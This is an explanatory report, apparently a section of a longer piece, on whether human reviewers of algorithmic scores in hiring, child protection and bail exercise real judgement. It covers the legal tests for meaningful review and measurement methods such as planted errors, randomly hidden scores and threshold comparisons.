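| SCHUFA judgment | Whether the decision draws strongly on the score | Probably automated, since the colour settled the result |
| Amsterdam Court of Appeal | Whether the company can show more than symbolic review | Probably automated, unless the employer has evidence besides her click |
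| UK Article 22A | Meaningful human involvement | Solely automated, in the ICO's view |
| California's regulations | Understanding, analysis and authority | No human involvement, since she analysed nothing besides the colour |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Whether the system allows effective oversight | No direct answer, since the provider did let her see everything |

Because the reviewer didn't use her authority or training, neither helps the employer meet any of the data protection tests. Under the AI Act, other questions would matter, such as whether the dashboard made applications marked red harder to open and whether the employer gave her enough time to read them.

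A UK employer could keep the procedure and offer the red candidates the statutory safeguards. An EU employer would need one of the three exceptions. It would struggle to argue that automatic rejection was necessary for a contract if a person could have read the applications. Either employer could instead have her read every application.

She reads the answers of some amber candidates but not others, so two people with the same amber rating and the same rejection email may have different legal rights. Neither can tell which kind of decision they received, and the employer can't either unless the software records which files she opened.

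Suppose she does read all 600 red applications, compares them with the CVs and still rejects everyone. Her review would now pass the guidelines, the UK definition and California's three requirements, even if she missed every good candidate among them.

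## How to measure whether reviewers decide for themselves

A hiring manager who reads all 600 applications the software marked red and still rejects everyone may satisfy the law, but her employer doesn't know whether she would have noticed a good candidate. To find out, it could slip 20 strong applications into the red pile. If she rejects all 20, she is not correcting the software's mistakes. Airports have tested baggage screeners in much the same way for at least two decades.

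### Fictional threats at airport X-ray machines

Threat image projection adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects a prohibited item. A message then tells her whether she caught a planted image, missed one or raised an alarm when there was none (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). If she caught one, she has to examine the bag again without it, in case the bag also contains a real threat.

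Airports typically plant images of threats in the X-rays of 1% to 4% of bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. To check whether the results reflected skill with real threats, they also looked at covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the planted ones. The planted images were therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would find.

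Judging one screener also takes many images, because some are much harder than others. Psychologists recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 for a test with consequences for the person, which means that at least 80% of the variation in results reflects real differences between people. In the first half-year, reaching that level took 159 planted images per screener. In the last, it took 324, because most screeners were finding nearly all the images and their results hardly differed. A caseworker at the Disclosure and Barring Service handles three or four referrals a day. If 3% of them were planted, she would see only about 13 planted referrals in half a year, so her employer could use them to assess the team but not her individually.

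Planting threats may also help screeners find real ones. The airport data can't establish this, because hit rates may have risen over the four years only because screeners got used to the same images. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on students who searched for rare letters on a screen. In one experiment, adding planted targets raised the detection of other targets from 68% to 76%, with no significant increase in false alarms. In another, students looked for two different letters, and the planted trials didn't improve detection of a letter that never appeared in them. If the same is true of case files, an agency that plants only misfiled criminal records will not make its staff better at noticing a parent's recent treatment. Its measured catch rate may also fall once it stops planting errors.

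### A catch rate of 30%

Suppose an agency plants 200 wrong scores, each in a file with evidence that a competent reviewer could see contradicts the score, and its reviewers correct 60. The catch rate is 60/200, or 30%. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), about 3.2 percentage points, and 1.96 standard errors either side gives a 95% interval of about 24% to 36%. For one reviewer who corrected six out of 20, the same formula gives roughly 10% to 50%. Both intervals treat the results as independent. If a few careful people made most of the 60 corrections, the agency should be less sure how a different group of staff would do.

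The agency should also count corrections of high and low scores separately. If 100 of the planted scores were too high and 100 were too low, the 60 corrections could consist of 55 high scores and only five low ones.

A reviewer who overrode three scores in ten at random would also have a catch rate of about 30%. The agency therefore has to include scores it knows to be right and count how often reviewers overturn them. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* distinguishes four outcomes, depending on whether a bag contains a threat and whether the screener reports one. Airports may record only some of these outcomes. Buser and colleagues could not calculate a false-alarm rate because the system recorded only how many bags screeners had rejected, and many of those bags broke the rules on liquids or electronics.

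The table applies a 30% catch rate to 1,000 real cases with 50 wrong scores. Without any review, there would be 50 errors.

| Share of right scores overturned | Wrong scores corrected | Right scores overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 0 | 35 |
| 1% | 15 | about 10 | about 45 |
| 5% | 15 | about 48 | about 83 |
| 30% | 15 | 285 | 320 |

Assuming all errors are equally serious, these reviewers do more good than harm only if they overturn fewer than about 1.6% of the right scores. Measuring such a low rate to within half a percentage point would take about 2,400 scores that the agency knows to be right, far more than the 200 wrong ones. An agency that skipped this measurement and rewarded staff for their catch rate would encourage them to override more scores, whether right or wrong.

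### Planting errors in files about people

An airport screener can recheck a bag in seconds, but a falsely low score in a real child's file could mean that nobody visits the child, unless someone intercepts the decision in time. Invented files avoid this danger. Some airport systems do the equivalent by inserting complete pre-recorded images of bags, with or without a threat, which also lets airports measure false alarms. Reviewing invented files still takes time from real families. At 12 minutes each, 200 files would take 40 hours.

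An invented family also has no caseworker for the call screener to phone. A test that uses only a file would leave out her most useful check, so it could underestimate how many real errors she catches. A colleague could play the caseworker, as auditors play passengers in covert tests, but that would cost more.

Reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes. According to Buser and colleagues, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners thought about a third of one airport's planted images looked unrealistic. A call screener who spots a fake will score too well on the test. It would be worse if she mistook a real family's file for a fake and paid it less attention. Agencies would need to replace the planted files often and check the results against real faults that are discovered later, such as the miscalculated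 scores in Allegheny County.

Many decisions also have no agreed right answer. Two experienced screeners might disagree about whether a hungry nine-year-old's family needs an investigation. The agency can still plant a factual error, such as another family's record, and ask reviewers what they found as well as what they decided. It needs both answers because a reviewer who notices the error may still have good reasons to reach the same decision. For other cases, the agency can compare decisions made under different conditions without judging whether each one is right.

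### Withholding the score at random

An agency could hide the score from reviewers in a random half of its cases. This fits a "no fully autonomous decisions" commitment, since a person still decides every case. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* how to use such a trial to compare a person alone, a person with the score, and the score alone. They applied the method to their own trial in Dane County, where the risk assessment did not measurably improve the judge's decisions.

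As in other bail studies, some outcomes are missing because nobody can observe how defendants who had to post cash bail would have behaved without it. A hypothetical trial might have 1,000 cases in each group.

| Result | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without payment, later misbehaved | 150 | 130 |
| Released without payment, behaved well | 600 | 590 |
| Had to post cash bail | 250 | 280 |

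With the score, the judge makes 20 fewer mistakes of leniency. Because the groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released without payment. The judge released ten fewer of these people with the score, so ten more must have faced cash bail needlessly. The score therefore prevents a net ten errors per 1,000 cases, although the total number of errors in each group is unknown. The method assumes that defendants don't know whether the judge saw a score, since this might change how they behave.

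The score alone is harder to assess because judges made every decision. If the judge released someone, the outcome is known whatever the score recommended. If the judge and the score both favored cash bail, any mistake counts equally against both. The difficult cases are those in which the judge required cash bail and the score recommended release, about 9% of the Dane County cases that the judge decided without seeing the score. Researchers can assume the best and then the worst about those defendants to get a range for the difference between the judge and the score. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that such ranges could be narrow enough to be useful.

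A trial of this kind also provides a baseline that an agreement rate alone lacks, which is how often decisions match the recommendation when the reviewer hasn't seen it. With all cash bail treated as one category, the Dane County judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and about 76% when the judge had, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway.

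*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, names the possible results. Suppose a reviewer alone makes 20 errors in 100 cases and the score alone makes 15. If she makes 12 with the score, the paper calls this "complementarity", because the two together do better than either alone. If she makes 17, the score helps her ("augmentation"), but using the score alone would prevent two more errors. If she makes 22, the score makes her decisions worse ("impairment"), and the agency should stop showing it to her. In the paper's model, complementarity gives way to a case for full automation as the software improves, even when the person has information the software lacks. An agency that found its reviewers useful would therefore have to repeat the trial after a major upgrade.

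A reviewer can make better decisions just by copying a good score, so improvement doesn't show that she used her own judgement. If her decisions with the score match those the score alone would produce in every case, she is probably copying it.

### Effects that change with use

A trial may measure how people behave with a score before they are used to it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects to address this. For example, reviewers who have never had a score might get 70% of cases right, then 78% on their first day with one, 72% after six months, and 65% if the agency then takes it away.

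The immediate effect is a gain of eight points. The habituation effect, the difference between long-time and first-time users, is a loss of six points. Their sum is the global effect, a gain of two points over never having had the score. The skilling effect, the difference between people who have just lost the score and people who never had it, is a loss of five points. A one-day trial would measure only the immediate effect.

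A negative habituation effect could mean that reviewers have begun to accept every score or to ignore the scores. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which. Planted scores would also help, because reviewers who increasingly defer to the scores catch fewer wrong ones, while reviewers who increasingly ignore them overturn more correct ones.

Hiding the score in random cases can give misleading results, even in a long trial. If each reviewer sees the score only half of the time, she never becomes as used to it as she would in normal work. In one of the paper's models, the more reviewers have used the score, the more often they agree with it, whether it is right or wrong. The table shows the result for yes-or-no decisions, using invented figures and a score that is right 90% of the time.

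| Stage | Agreement with the score | Catch rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 70% | 30% | 66% |
| Long trial with half of the scores hidden | 80% | 20% | 74% |
| Long use with every score shown | 90% | 10% | 82% |

The trial overstates the catch rate by ten points and understates accuracy by eight. These reviewers can't tell right scores from wrong ones, so they do better by deferring to a tool that is usually right. If they instead learned from repeated errors to ignore a good tool, the trial would make the tool look more helpful than it would be in normal use.

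The proposed remedy is to randomise reviewers instead of cases. Some reviewers always see the score, some never do, and the rest start or stop seeing it at different dates. This design can measure all four effects, but it needs many reviewers. In simulations of growing automation bias, it needed at least about 175 reviewers to estimate the average global effect more accurately than hiding the score on random cases when past use had a strong influence, and more than 3,600 when the influence was weak. Grimon and Mills had about 170 workers in their whole child protection trial. A smaller agency could assign each reviewer to always or never see the score, which measures the global effect but not the other three. Colleagues also influence each other, so the agency might have to randomise whole offices.

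These results come from mathematics and simulation, and the size of the problem in real agencies is unknown. The effect of Kentucky's bail scores faded, which is a reason to take the problem seriously. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed had dealt with repeated exposure.

### Second reviewers, thresholds and later outcomes

Comparing a reviewer's decisions with those of a second reviewer who doesn't see the score can show how much the score sways the first. The EDPS distinguishes checking a colleague's decision from assessing the same case without knowing what the colleague decided. Independent assessment is the better test, because a checker might defer to her colleague just as the colleague may have deferred to the score.

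People disagree about difficult cases anyway, so disagreement between a reviewer who saw the score and one who didn't isn't enough to prove deference. Suppose a reviewer who couldn't see the score reached the opposite conclusion to it in 100 files. If colleagues who saw the score agreed with it in 65 of those files, and another group who couldn't see it agreed with it in 40, the score changed only about 25 decisions rather than 65. This comparison doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it suits hiring and child protection, but it also can't show whether the 25 changes were improvements. It requires two extra readings of every file in the sample.

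An easier test compares cases just above and just below a threshold. Under Allegheny County's original rule, a placement score of 18 triggered the "mandatory screen-in" label and 17 did not. Each score covers a range of predicted risks, so an analyst would use the exact predictions and look only at families close to the threshold. Suppose screeners investigated 50% of the families just below it and 62% of those just above. Their risks would be too similar to explain the difference, so the label, together with the need for a supervisor's approval, would have changed about 12 in 100 decisions near the threshold.

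An agency can make this comparison with its existing records, but it learns nothing about how much a score influences decisions far from the threshold. The comparison also fails if staff adjust their answers to move a case across the threshold, as some Polish clerks may have done when they chose a person's main obstacle to work.

Agencies can also check how cases turned out after a reviewer overrode the score. This method has the same problem of missing outcomes as studies of bail, and a log of overrides also omits the wrong scores the reviewer accepted. If 50 of 1,000 scores are wrong and a reviewer makes ten overrides, all of them correct, her override record is perfect but she has caught only 20% of the errors. The agency should therefore also follow up a sample of the cases in which she agreed with the score. In child protection, it may have to wait years for the outcomes.

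### What published rules require

British guidance suggests testing reviewers with planted errors but does not require it. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, expects organisations to log overrides with reasons, test samples of decisions and give reviewers a manageable caseload. Under "options to consider", it lists "mystery shopping exercises" that use deliberately misleading information, apparently to see whether the reviewer disagrees with the AI. The EDPS's non-binding paper recommends auditing how far staff rely on a system and suggests threat image projection as a model for keeping them alert.

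None of the published AI company policies described earlier sets a catch rate or a limit on false corrections. Such figures would make Anthropic's requirement of meaningful review easier to enforce.

Aviation rules are stricter. Many countries require threat image projection, according to Riz à Porta and colleagues, and the EU prescribes extra training for screeners whose results fall below a set level. A commitment about risk scores could similarly require reviewers to correct at least half of 200 planted errors a year and overturn at most 1% of correct scores. With 50 wrong scores in 1,000 cases, reviewers who just met both conditions would reduce the errors from 50 to about 35. Someone other than the agency or its supplier would have to choose the planted errors, because either could meet the target by making them easy to spot.
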